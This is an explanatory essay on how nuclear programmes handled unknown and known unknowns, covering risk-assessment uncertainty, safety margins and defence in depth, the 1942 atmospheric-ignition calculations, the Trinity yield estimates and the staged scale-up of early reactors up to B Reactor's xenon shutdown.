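# Unknown unknowns in nuclear engineering and how nuclear programmes guarded against them

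## Models, margins and unknown unknowns in nuclear engineering

Since the 1940s, nuclear engineers have often had to commit to reactor and weapon designs before they could test them at full size. They calculated how a reactor or weapon would behave from models, which consisted of equations, tables of measured data and lists of possible accidents. Several of these models left out something important. An *unknown unknown* is a phenomenon or event missing from a model because the engineers have not thought of it. A *known unknown* is a gap that they have recognised but not yet measured or modelled, so they can at least leave a margin for it.

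Nuclear programmes used *guards*, meaning anything that limits harm when a model is wrong, such as spare capacity, a smaller test first, a thick wall or a long stretch of empty land. Some guards limited the harm from errors their designers had never imagined, but others failed against hazards that someone had already documented.

### Fission, reactivity and decay heat

When a neutron, an uncharged particle, strikes the nucleus of a suitable heavy atom such as uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split, which is called fission. Fission releases energy, two lighter nuclei (the *fission products*) and usually two or three neutrons. If those neutrons split other nuclei in turn, the result is a chain reaction.

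Neutrons start out fast and slow down as they collide with the materials around them. Many are absorbed by steel, coolant and other matter that does not fission, as *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), a US Department of Energy training handbook, explains. Engineers write *k* for the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. *Reactivity* is (*k* − 1)/*k*, which measures how far a reactor is above or below the point at which its chain reaction just sustains itself. Power holds steady when reactivity is zero, rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative. Operators adjust reactivity with control rods, which absorb neutrons, but it also changes by itself. The causes listed in *Reactor Operation*, another training handbook, include the temperature of the fuel and coolant and two fission products, xenon and samarium.

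To predict any of this, engineers need *cross-sections*. A cross-section measures how likely a nucleus is to undergo a given reaction with a passing neutron. Its unit is the barn, an area of 10⁻²⁸ square metres, and a nucleus with a large cross-section behaves like a large target. Physicists have to find the values by experiment, according to the University of Washington's *cross section*, a set of course notes. For *N* nuclei of one kind, each with cross-section σ, in a stream of Φ neutrons per square metre per second, the number of reactions per second is

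*R* = *N* × σ × Φ

and the total absorption in a core is a sum of such terms, one for each kind of nucleus present. A badly measured σ makes one term too large or too small. A kind of nucleus that nobody thought to include adds nothing to the calculated sum, however many neutrons it swallows in the real core, which is roughly how xenon surprised the operators of the first large reactors.

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because its fission products go on decaying. The engineer Touran (2011) puts this *decay heat* at 6 or 7 per cent of full power at the moment of shutdown and less than 1 per cent a day later. For a reactor running at 1,000 megawatts, Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives 70 megawatts just after shutdown, about 20 within the first hour and 10 within the first day. *Reactor Operation* gives lower figures of 5 to 6 per cent at first and about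 1 per cent after an hour. These are rules of thumb, and the true value depends on how long the reactor ran and at what power. By any of these estimates, a large reactor needs cooling long after shutdown.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, makes extensive use of *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), a method that lists accident sequences, estimates how often each would occur and adds up the frequencies. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) explain how the agency wants analysts to handle uncertainty in the result. They set aside randomness, such as when a pump happens to break, and divide the remaining uncertainty, which comes from the analysts' lack of knowledge, into three kinds.

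*Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the numbers that go into a PRA. For example, a PRA needs the rate at which a certain pump fails to start, but such failures are rare and there is little data on them, so analysts use a range of possible values instead of a single one.

*Model uncertainty* is doubt about the equations or, more broadly, about which of several approaches to use when none is clearly right. Drouin and colleagues give the example of the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps, which may leak if they lose their cooling. Experts have modelled the leak in different ways, so analysts pick one assumption and then check how much the result changes under another.

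*Completeness uncertainty* is doubt about what the analysis has left out. A plant's PRA may omit earthquakes or accidents during shutdown, and its analysts will know that it does. It may also omit a failure mechanism that nobody has recognised. In *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022) call the recognised omissions known unknowns and the rest unknown unknowns. Both add nothing to the calculated risk, because it is a sum over listed accident sequences. Analysts can make a rough allowance for earthquakes, but they can't calculate one for a mechanism nobody has recognised. Drouin and colleagues write that unknown failure modes "cannot be addressed analytically", and leave them to defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring.

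Whether a hazard is "unknown" also depends on who is assessing it. Siu (2020), an NRC adviser giving his own views in the talk *PRA and Risk-Informed Decision Making at the NRC*, illustrates this with the myth of Daedalus, who built wings of feathers and wax. Siu's Daedalus has a short list of hazards: scorching if the flyer goes too high, damp feathers if he goes too low, and losing the way. Siu then charts further scenarios, some from modern hang gliding, by how conceivable they would have been to Daedalus. These include clear-air turbulence and mid-air collision, which a hang-glider pilot today would readily list as hazards.

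The same gap exists between people working at the same time. Evidence of a hazard may be in a geologist's paper or another plant's incident file but missing from the model a design team uses. The hazard is then an unknown unknown for that team, though not for the industry. More research will help only if nobody knows about the hazard; otherwise, the failure is in who reads the evidence and who has to act on it.

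### What each guard can absorb

A *safety margin* is the distance between the condition that engineers expect and the condition at which the system fails. Reactor designers provide a shutdown margin, which is a reserve of neutron absorption. Under the stuck-rod criterion, the control rods must be able to shut the reactor down even if one of them fails to work. The margin protects against any unexpected increase in reactivity up to its size, so designers do not have to predict the cause. It does not protect against other kinds of surprise. For example, a core with a large shutdown margin will still overheat if the cooling fails, because neutron absorbers do not remove decay heat.

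Flood protection shows how easily engineers can add a safety margin to the wrong quantity. A plant's *design basis*, the set of events and conditions it is formally designed to withstand, may include a flood of a certain height, and a somewhat higher wall covers an error in that height. But Bensi and colleagues point out that height may not capture all the loads that can make a structure fail. A higher wall does little against moving water that scours foundations, waves and debris that strike the wall, or a long flood that can do damage a shorter one of the same height would not.

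*Staged scale-up* means building or running a system in steps of increasing size or power, with measurements at each step before the next. It is probably the best of the guards at finding an unknown unknown, because a real machine includes phenomena that the model leaves out. It works when the effect grows gradually and appears before the engineers move to the next step. Engineers can miss a *cliff edge*, a point past which a small worsening of conditions causes a large jump in damage, if it lies between two steps. They can also miss slow changes, such as a metal turning brittle over years, and events too rare to be likely in any trial period.

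In a *bounding calculation*, analysts make every doubtful assumption unfavourable and check whether the result is still safe. They may suppose, for instance, that any fire in a given room destroys all the equipment there and that no sprinkler works. If the plant is still safe, they do not need to work out how fires really spread. This deals with much of the parameter uncertainty and a fair amount of the model uncertainty. In the 2017 guidance, Drouin and colleagues define the bound as the worst credible outcome "of all known possible outcomes", where "credible" means that relevant experts could believe it on a sound technical basis. The bound therefore does not cover outcomes that no expert has imagined. A bound based on a law of physics is stronger. Energy conservation, for example, limits every process, including those that analysts have not listed, provided that the calculation counts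 all the energy available.

Pessimistic assumptions can also mislead. Siu observes that assuming equipment fails immediately is "not necessarily conservative", because real operators, who cannot tell that it cannot be recovered, might waste time trying to use it.

*Physical barriers and distance* limit the harm after something has gone wrong. In a typical power reactor, metal cladding encloses the fuel, a steel vessel and its piping enclose the cladding, and a containment building encloses them all. Regulators also favour sites away from dense populations. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) cites the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the containment prevented a significant release even though the combination of events was completely unexpected. A barrier can work even if nobody foresaw the accident, but it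 fails if the accident raises the pressure beyond the barrier's strength or opens a path around it. Distance has no parts that can break, but planners choose it from an estimate of how much material could escape and where the wind would carry it.

*Defence in depth* is the use of several successive protections, so that no single failure or error leads to harm. The NRC's *Defense in Depth*, a short historical note, traces the name to the trench systems of the First World War and the agency's own use of it to the Manhattan Project. If three protections each fail once in a hundred demands, and fail independently, all three fail together once in a million. But if a single event, such as a flood that reaches every pump, disables all three once in a thousand demands, the combined failure rate is about one in a thousand, roughly a thousand times higher than if they failed independently.

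So defence in depth protects well against an error about any one layer, but poorly against an error about what the layers have in common. Designers respond with diversity. In the 2016 history, Drouin and colleagues compare a ship with four engines to a ship with one, and add that total failure would be even less likely if the engines were of different types. Nuclear engineers have long disagreed about how far a good risk assessment could replace this layering.

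The remaining guard is *monitoring with the power to stop*, in which somebody watches the machine and has both the authority and the means to halt it. This suits surprises that develop slowly and show on the instruments. It fails when a surprise develops faster than the people watching can react, as any explosion does, or when they cannot stop the process. Control rods can end a chain reaction in seconds, but operators cannot turn off decay heat. Instruments can also miss a surprise, because designers tend to put gauges where they expect trouble.

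### Sizing a margin

That last weakness is one form of a problem that affects nearly every guard. Engineers size a margin with the same model whose error the margin is meant to cover. Suppose a model predicts a load *L* on a structure, and engineers build it to carry 1.2*L*. If the model omits a further load *x*, the structure stands only if *x* is smaller than 0.2*L*. The model does not give the size of *x*, so however precisely the engineers calculate *L*, the 20 per cent is still a guess about something they have not thought of. Planners face the same problem when they set an evacuation distance from a predicted release or choose the steps of a scale-up from a predicted curve.

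NRC practice has the same problem. If analysis cannot account for unknown failure modes, and the agency therefore relies on margins and defence in depth to guard against them, then analysis cannot show how much margin or how many layers are enough. An NRC task force partly acknowledged this in 2012, according to a history by Drouin and colleagues. It noted that after decades of use there were still no clear criteria for adequate defence in depth and no guidance on how much was sufficient.

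Engineers can reduce this circularity by sizing a guard from something other than the model. They can test a component until it breaks, check how wrong earlier predictions of the same kind were, or rely on a conservation law. Often they have used a generous round number out of habit. None of these methods is complete. A record of past errors, for example, contains only the surprises that have already happened. It is hard to judge from first principles how well the methods work, so the historical record is a better guide, because it covers cases where the omitted phenomenon eventually appeared or people had to decide whether it would. These cases can be compared by asking what the model left out, who, if anyone, knew, which guard was meant to keep the error from causing harm, and whether it did.

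## Atmospheric ignition, a danger excluded by calculation alone

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley, California, to work out how an atomic bomb, which nobody had yet built, might behave. One of them, Edward Teller, hoped to use the bomb's heat to ignite a large vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. He also asked what the bomb would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. If the heat made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fusion would release more heat, and the burning might spread through the whole atmosphere.

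Most guards are useless against atmospheric ignition. No wall would contain it, no site would be far enough away, and a smaller bomb's failure to ignite the air would not show that the next size up was safe. The remaining guard was a bounding calculation. In the terms used earlier, ignition was a known unknown, because Teller had named it but nobody had measured the cross-section for a reaction between two nitrogen nuclei.

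### Recollections and documents

Almost everything known about the 1942 discussion comes from memory. The fullest account is by Hans Bethe, who went on to head the theoretical division at Los Alamos. He gave it in a 1991 interview, which the science journalist Horgan transcribes in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe recalled that Robert Oppenheimer took Teller's question straight to his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei, which repel each other because both are positively charged, could get close enough to react. He found it "just incredibly unlikely", and recalled that Teller and Oppenheimer were quickly convinced.

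Compton remembered the episode differently. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), he wrote in his memoir *Atomic Quest* that he and Oppenheimer discussed the danger at his holiday house in Michigan and concluded that they needed further experiments. Both accounts could be true, because Bethe said that Compton never saw his calculations. But they leave unclear how far the matter was settled, and when.

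Most of the written evidence dates from after the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, on 16 July 1945. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that a hydrogen bomb had no chance of igniting the air, and that the risk had been greater at Trinity, when the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had some reason to play up the earlier uncertainty. Bethe published a non-technical argument in March 1946. The document that people usually cite as having cleared Trinity is Los Alamos report LA-602, a detailed calculation by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the test, but it probably follows similar reasoning to a report that Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote in 1943.

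### Energy gained and energy lost

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller started from the principle that a fire can spread only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses. They set out to calculate the rates of energy production and loss in hot air. Wherever they were unsure of a number, they chose the value that made ignition more likely.

They looked mainly at nitrogen because the other common nuclei in air, such as oxygen, are more stable and yield little energy. The energy produced per second, for each nitrogen nucleus, is

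gain = ½ × *N* × ⟨σ*v*⟩ × *Q*

Here *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, σ is the cross-section, *v* is the relative speed of two nuclei, and *Q* is the energy released by one reaction. The angle brackets mean an average over the speeds in the hot gas, and the half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

They took σ to be 2 barns, roughly the target area that one nitrogen nucleus presents to another, which assumes that every collision causes a reaction. They took *Q* to be 17.7 MeV, the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei rearrange into magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). An MeV, or million electronvolts, is the energy an electron gains in crossing a million volts. They ran the calculation once with σ at 2 barns at every energy, as though the nuclei did not repel each other. They ran it again with σ decreasing at energies below about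 8.5 MeV, following George Gamow's theory of how nuclei occasionally tunnel through their mutual repulsion.

Energy is lost through electrons, which emit X-rays when they swerve past nuclei, a process called bremsstrahlung. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. Fusion heats the nuclei first, and they pass the heat on to the electrons only gradually, so Konopinski and his co-authors gave nuclei and electrons separate temperatures. This was another choice that made ignition easier in their calculation, because cooler electrons radiate less.

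Temperatures here are in MeV, with 1 MeV corresponding to about 11.6 billion degrees. With σ fixed at 2 barns, each nitrogen nucleus contributes an energy gain of about 0.42 × √*T* MeV per microsecond, where *T* is the temperature of the nuclei. At low temperatures the loss is about 1.7 × √*T*ₑ in the same units, where *T*ₑ is the electron temperature. If the two temperatures were equal, the air would lose about four times as much energy as it gained. But as the nuclei get hotter, the gap between the two temperatures widens and the ratio of loss to gain shrinks.

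Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". It falls to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, and they described this as the one disquieting feature of their result.

The margin of 1.6 applies at about 120 billion degrees (10 MeV), some 100,000 times hotter than the roughly one million degrees that Bethe (1946) gave for the air around an atomic bomb. By the arithmetic in LA-602, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV, which would take roughly 1,500 tonnes of fissile material burning with perfect efficiency and putting all its energy into the air. The Trinity device contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021).

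The assumed cross-section was also above those measured when experimenters fired neutrons and alpha particles at nitrogen, which peaked at around an eighth of a barn. Konopinski and his colleagues considered hydrogen too, since a bomb might raise clouds of steam from the ocean. They expected its cross-section with nitrogen to be no more than about 1 barn, so hydrogen could not make matters worse than they had already assumed.

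They had left a further energy loss out of the ratio. X-rays escape freely from a small ball of hot air, but in a larger one they collide with hot electrons on the way out and, on average, carry off some of the electrons' energy. This process, a form of Compton scattering, would make a spreading fire lose energy faster as it grew, and would become important once the burning had travelled roughly a hundred metres. The abstract of LA-602 cites Compton scattering to rule out a chain reaction even with much larger bombs, so Wiescher and Langanke seem too pessimistic in reading it as leaving that danger open.

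LA-602 ends more cautiously. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had bounded every process they could list, but they allowed a "distant probability" that some less simple mode of burning, which they could not specify, might sustain itself. They added that a reaction which died out within a few hundred metres could still do worldwide harm through its shock and radioactivity. Because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis, they called further work "highly desirable".

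In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure fusion between nuclei such as nitrogen and oxygen. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly what the measurements were for. They found that fusion was less likely than the 2-barn assumption implied. Wiescher and Langanke add that a bomb heats air to only a few million degrees, so colliding nuclei very rarely have enough energy to overcome their repulsion. They also point out that the 50-megaton Soviet test of 1961, the largest ever, did not ignite the atmosphere. The measurements are better evidence than the test, because nobody would have survived to report an ignition. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore laboratory in California, reexamined the problem and concluded that neither the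 air nor the oceans could sustain such a burn under any circumstances.

### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number in this story is in none of these calculations. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *American Weekly*. According to Buck, he had decided to stop the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly below that. (Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, nine times smaller, which is probably a slip.)

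The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. LA-602 compares two rates of energy flow. It gives no probability of catastrophe, and a reader could not derive one from it, since a safety factor of 1.6 does not measure likelihood.

It is less clear whether Compton said it. Kent thinks he did, because Compton apparently never corrected an account that made him look willing to gamble with the human race. In 1976 Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000, in a message that a colleague relayed to Kent, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and called it far too large. This second explanation assumes that Compton did give a number, so it fits poorly with the first, but under both explanations the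 number did not come from a calculation.

If Compton meant what Buck reported, he regarded a three-in-a-million risk as roughly the most the wartime project could justify. In a world of a little over two billion people, that risk amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting later generations. Kent notes that the figure seems to have caused no controversy among the magazine's readers.

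### The chance that the argument is wrong

Physicists could honestly arrive at a number like Compton's only by estimating how likely they were to have made a mistake. In March 1946, before the Navy's planned underwater test, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, raised a similar point with Bethe. He wrote that even the best intellect lacks the imagination to foresee what may happen when people go far into new territory.

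Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned the worry into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

where P(*X*|*A*) means the probability of *X* given that *A* is true. A safety study supplies only P(*X*|*A*), because it cannot fully allow for its own mistakes. The public, however, is exposed to P(*X*).

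Suppose a study puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that its argument has a flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is again one in a thousand. Then

P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Making the study more precise, say by cutting its one in a billion to one in a trillion, would barely change the total.

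Ord and colleagues support the guess of a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw with an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Biomedical papers are a rough guide to nuclear physics, which may be less prone to error, but some flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues also cite the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, in which a serious model failed in a hard science with lives at stake.

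A flawed argument may still have a true conclusion. The formula accounts for this with the term P(*X*|not *A*), and the example assumes that even a flawed study would be right about safety 999 times in 1,000. The total depends heavily on that guess. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw were one in a million instead, the total would drop to about two in a billion, 500 times lower. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate.

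They also give an example for the other side, in which experts accepted a flawed safety argument but its conclusion held up. A particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, ran for its first five years on an argument that relied partly on the survival of planets and stars. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that this argument overlooked a bias in the evidence, since observers can exist only where their planet has survived, however dangerous the universe may be. They corrected for the bias and found a risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the earlier bound of about two in a billion.

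There is a specific reason to expect the same for atmospheric ignition. Most mistakes in a bounding calculation are harmless, because a mistake is dangerous only if it understates the danger by more than the safety margin. At bomb temperatures that margin was enormous. LA-602 was not correct in every detail, since it used a cross-section that was too high, but that error was deliberate and on the safe side. *A* is therefore a cruder category than it looks, because what matters is the chance of a mistake big enough to reverse the conclusion. For the bombs of 1945, that chance was probably far smaller than one in a thousand.

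A second, independent argument also lowers the total. If each argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total in the worked example falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. This reduction depends largely on independence, as it did for layers of protection. If there is one chance in 10,000 that the two arguments share a mistake, the total rises again to about one in ten million. Kent makes this point about colliders, where the evidence from astronomy depends on some of the same theory as the theoretical arguments it is meant to support.

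The arguments about the air were fairly independent by that standard. In his 1946 article Bethe reasoned mainly from the slowness of the reactions. Most of a bomb's weight is inert material, which keeps the surrounding air and water much cooler than the centre of a star, where the temperature is about 20 million degrees. Even in stars the most likely reactions take millions of years. The first version of the LA-602 calculation ignores the repulsion between nuclei and relies on the escape of radiation. A mistake in Gamow's theory would therefore damage Bethe's argument but not that version of the calculation, and a mistake about X-rays would leave most of Bethe's argument intact. He offered the survival of ordinary elements in stars only as a third, supplementary line of evidence, because astronomers had worked out the temperatures inside stars partly from theory.

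Together, these make Compton's figure look much too high for the Trinity bomb, as Bethe said. They do not automatically apply to other weapons, and Bethe insisted on a new, detailed study before any test of an improved bomb.

### The yield of the Trinity test

The physicists who were sure that Trinity would not ignite the air had very little idea how big the explosion would be. To exclude ignition, they needed only to show that one quantity was much smaller than another. The yield depended on how evenly explosives would squeeze a ball of plutonium, which nobody had tried with a complete device. Carr quotes the test director, Kenneth Bainbridge, on the "enormous step" from experiments and theory to a practical bomb. Two days before the test, a rehearsal without plutonium seemed to show that the bomb would fail, but Bethe went through the data again within hours and decided that it would probably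 work.

According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, the planners designed the test for a yield between 100 and 10,000 tons of TNT and planned safety measures for up to 20,000. On 10 July they put the most probable yield at 4,000 tons.

The staff also ran a betting pool on the yield. Teller picked about 45,000 tons. Bethe picked 8,000 and Oppenheimer 300, according to Science Musings (1992), citing a history by Richard Rhodes, though Atomic Archive gives Oppenheimer's bet as 200. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist in charge of the explosives, guessed about 1,000. In an interview in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, he said he had no confidence in the physicists' yield calculations. Norman Ramsey supposedly bet on zero at one point. Isidor Rabi arrived late, took the last number left, 18,000, and won.

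Fermi jokingly offered a different bet, on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Bethe later said that the possibility never crossed his mind during the test. But the flash was so much longer and brighter than James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, expected that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had ignited.

At the Trinity test, Fermi dropped slips of paper as the blast wave passed, saw them shift about two and a half metres, and estimated a yield of 10,000 tons of TNT. Chemists then compared the fission products in the debris with the leftover plutonium, which gave about 18,000 tons. Los Alamos National Laboratory dates the first official value, 18,600 tons, to 1945, and a revision to 1963. The later official figure was 21,000 tons. Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, measured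 the stable remains of short-lived fission products in glass from the site and estimated 24,800 tons, give or take 2,000.

On that figure, the planners' most probable value was too low by a factor of six, and the yield exceeded the 20,000 tons for which they had made safety provisions. Distance protected people against this error. The nearest observers were in bunkers 10,000 yards away, in a stretch of desert with few inhabitants. Soldiers stood ready to evacuate nearby towns but did not have to, although Carr judges the safety plan "somewhat lacking" in hindsight. The argument against ignition did not depend on these precautions. The device contained 6 kilograms of plutonium, compared with the 1,500 tonnes in the LA-602 estimate, a margin many times larger than the sixfold error in the yield.

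## The first reactors, stepwise scale-up and the xenon surprise

Reactor builders could start with a stack of graphite and uranium too small to sustain a chain reaction and work upwards, whereas no small experiment could have shown whether a bomb would ignite the air. Between 1941 and 1944 the American wartime project went from such stacks to a 250-megawatt plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, taking measurements at each step. One intermediate reactor revealed a problem with reactor-made plutonium early enough for the bomb designers to change their design, but it did not reveal that the full-size plant would shut itself down within a day of starting.

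### From graphite stacks to Hanford

When uranium-238, which makes up more than 99 per cent of natural uranium, absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239. This decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's public account of the project, gives half-lives of 23 minutes and 2.3 days for the two steps. (A half-life is the time in which half of a sample decays.) Uranium-238 absorbed so many neutrons that barely enough were left to split the much rarer uranium-235 and keep the reaction going. Designers therefore spaced lumps of uranium through a block of graphite, which slows neutrons but absorbs few of them. They called such a reactor a *pile*.

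For a pile so large that no neutrons escape, Smyth writes the multiplication *k* as a product of four factors:

*k* = ε × *p* × *f* × η

Here ε accounts for the few extra neutrons from fissions caused by fast neutrons, and *p* is the chance that a neutron slows down without uranium-238 capturing it. The factor *f* is the chance that uranium, rather than something else in the pile, absorbs the slow neutron, and η is the number of new neutrons that result. Cooling water, metal tubes and impurities all reduce *f*. A real pile also loses neutrons through its surface, though a bigger pile loses a smaller share.

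In 1941, Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University measured *k* in "exponential piles". John Marshall, a young physicist there, describes them in *John Marshall's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History) as graphite prisms, taller than they were wide, with uranium inside. With a neutron source at the bottom, the number of neutrons fell exponentially with height, and the physicists could work out from the rate of decrease how a much larger pile would behave. The piles produced essentially no power because every chain reaction in them died out.

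Chicago Pile-1, which had no cooling system, sustained the first chain reaction on 2 December 1942 at half a watt and reached 200 watts ten days later. Fermi's group then rebuilt it outside the city at the Argonne site, where it normally ran at a few kilowatts, and used it to measure how strongly various materials absorbed neutrons. The X-10 pile at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, an air-cooled pilot plant, followed in November 1943. The Department of Energy's *B Reactor* gives X-10's initial design output as 1,000 kilowatts.

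| Pile | Start | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential piles | 1941 | practically none |
| Chicago Pile-1 | December 1942 | 0.5 watts, then 200 watts |
| Chicago Pile-1, rebuilt at Argonne | 1943 | a few kilowatts |
| X-10 | November 1943 | 1,000 kilowatts (initial design) |
| B Reactor, Hanford | September 1944 | 250,000 kilowatts (design) |

The last step increased power by a factor of 250 and replaced air cooling with water cooling. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, there was no time to build another pilot plant in between.

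### Approaching criticality

Each new pile had to pass the point at which its chain reaction just sustains itself. Well beyond that point, the power can rise faster than anyone can control, so physicists needed to know how close they were before they reached it.

They could find out with a neutron source and a counter. If the source supplies *S* neutrons per generation, and each generation is *k* times the size of the one before, the total settles at

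*S* × (1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = *S* / (1 − *k*)

The pile therefore multiplies the source by *M* = 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. *M* is awkward to extrapolate because it grows without limit near criticality, but its inverse, 1/*M* = 1 − *k*, falls to zero. Physicists estimate 1/*M* by dividing the count rate before loading by the current rate, plot it against the amount of fuel, and extend the line through the last two points until it reaches zero.

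Suppose the counter gives 100 counts a minute before any fuel goes in.

| Tubes loaded | Counts per minute | 1/*M* | Predicted critical loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | – |
| 200 | 200 | 0.50 | 400 tubes |
| 300 | 357 | 0.28 | 427 tubes |
| 360 | 690 | 0.145 | 424 tubes |

After 200 tubes, the line predicts that the pile will go critical at 400. A cautious crew adds at most half the remaining tubes at each step, so it loads 100 more and counts again. The new prediction is 427, and the crew adds 60 of the remaining 127. The prediction is now 424, so the next step should be no more than 32 tubes. The steps get smaller as the pile approaches criticality, and the crew corrects its prediction after each one.

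Criticality is unusual among dangerous thresholds because the neutron count rate shows how close it is. But a counter too near the source mostly registers neutrons coming straight from the source, which can make the pile look further from critical than it is. Crews therefore use several counters and trust the latest readings most.

The physicists at Hanford updated their prediction during loading in much the same way. B Reactor went critical with 400 tubes of fuel when there was no cooling water, but it needed more than 800 with water in the tubes because water absorbs neutrons.

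When a pile is slightly above critical, its power rises slowly enough to control because a little under 1 per cent of fission neutrons emerge seconds or minutes late. The theoretical physicist John Wheeler said in the museum's *John Wheeler's Interview (1965)* that these delayed neutrons "made all the difference". When Dale Babcock, a chemist from the DuPont company, worried about control, Fermi let him operate the Chicago pile. Babcock recalled in the museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)* that he took three or four minutes to raise the power from one to five on the scale, and that Fermi told him he was a very careful young man.

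These steps measure *k* in a pile with fresh fuel, running at almost no power. The fission products that build up during operation are not yet present, so even a perfect approach to criticality could not have revealed their effects.

### Plutonium-240 and the abandoned gun design

X-10 did give warning of one surprise. Designers at Los Alamos were planning a gun-type plutonium bomb, which would fire one piece of plutonium into another. A gun is slow by nuclear standards, so a stray neutron could start the chain reaction before the pieces had fully come together, wasting most of the plutonium. Some stray neutrons come from *spontaneous fission*, in which a nucleus splits without being struck by a neutron. Early plutonium samples, made in particle accelerators, had a rate of spontaneous fission low enough for the gun to work.

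In the spring of 1944 Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos measured the first plutonium samples from X-10 and found a spontaneous fission rate several times higher than in earlier samples. The cause was a second isotope, plutonium-240. The Manhattan District's official history (1946) explains that it forms when plutonium-239 captures a neutron. The amount depends on total neutron exposure, so plutonium from the far more intense Hanford piles would contain more of it. The two isotopes are chemically the same, and separating them would have required another huge plant. In July Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun and turned to implosion, which it tested at Trinity a year later. Hanford's operators later limited the plutonium in their fuel to about 200 grams per tonne of uranium to keep down the amount of plutonium-240.

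The chemist Glenn Seaborg had raised the possibility in 1943, so this was a known unknown, and Segrè's group was already measuring the right quantity. A pilot plant could also reveal the effect, because plutonium-240 accumulates and even a weak pile produces a detectable amount if the uranium stays in it long enough. Xenon, which stopped B Reactor, does not keep accumulating in this way.

### The day B Reactor stopped

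Workers began loading B Reactor on 13 September 1944, and it started up at 10:48 p.m. on 26 September, according to the Department of Energy's *The B Reactor National Historic Landmark* (2020). Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that for the first few hours after midnight it ran without incident at a higher power than any earlier chain reaction. That power was still a small fraction of the design output, and it did not exceed about 9 megawatts during the first run. Then the operators had to keep pulling the control rods further out to hold the power steady. By the evening of 27 September the rods were fully withdrawn and the reaction stopped. The reactor was "dead, just plain dead", recalled the physicist Leona Marshall, quoted in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*.

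Her husband John came on shift just as it happened. He and the chief operator looked for a water leak, and then for a leak of the helium that filled the spaces in the graphite, because air in its place would have lowered reactivity by about 1 per cent. Marshall said they found neither. On the next shift George Weil, another physicist, had the rods withdrawn to measure how far below critical the pile was. The reaction started again, then stopped again some hours later.

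In 1965 Wheeler recalled other theories, such as radiation making boron in the river water settle on the tubes like scale, or nitrogen building up in the graphite. These explained the decline better than the recovery. Wheeler reasoned that a *poison*, an unwanted absorber of neutrons, must be radioactive if it disappeared while the pile stood idle. It also took hours to build up, so it probably came from a radioactive parent. As he explained in Web of Stories' *More detailed account of the Hanford problems. Fermi's agreement*, parent and daughter each had to last several hours, and a wall chart of nuclei led him to iodine and xenon.

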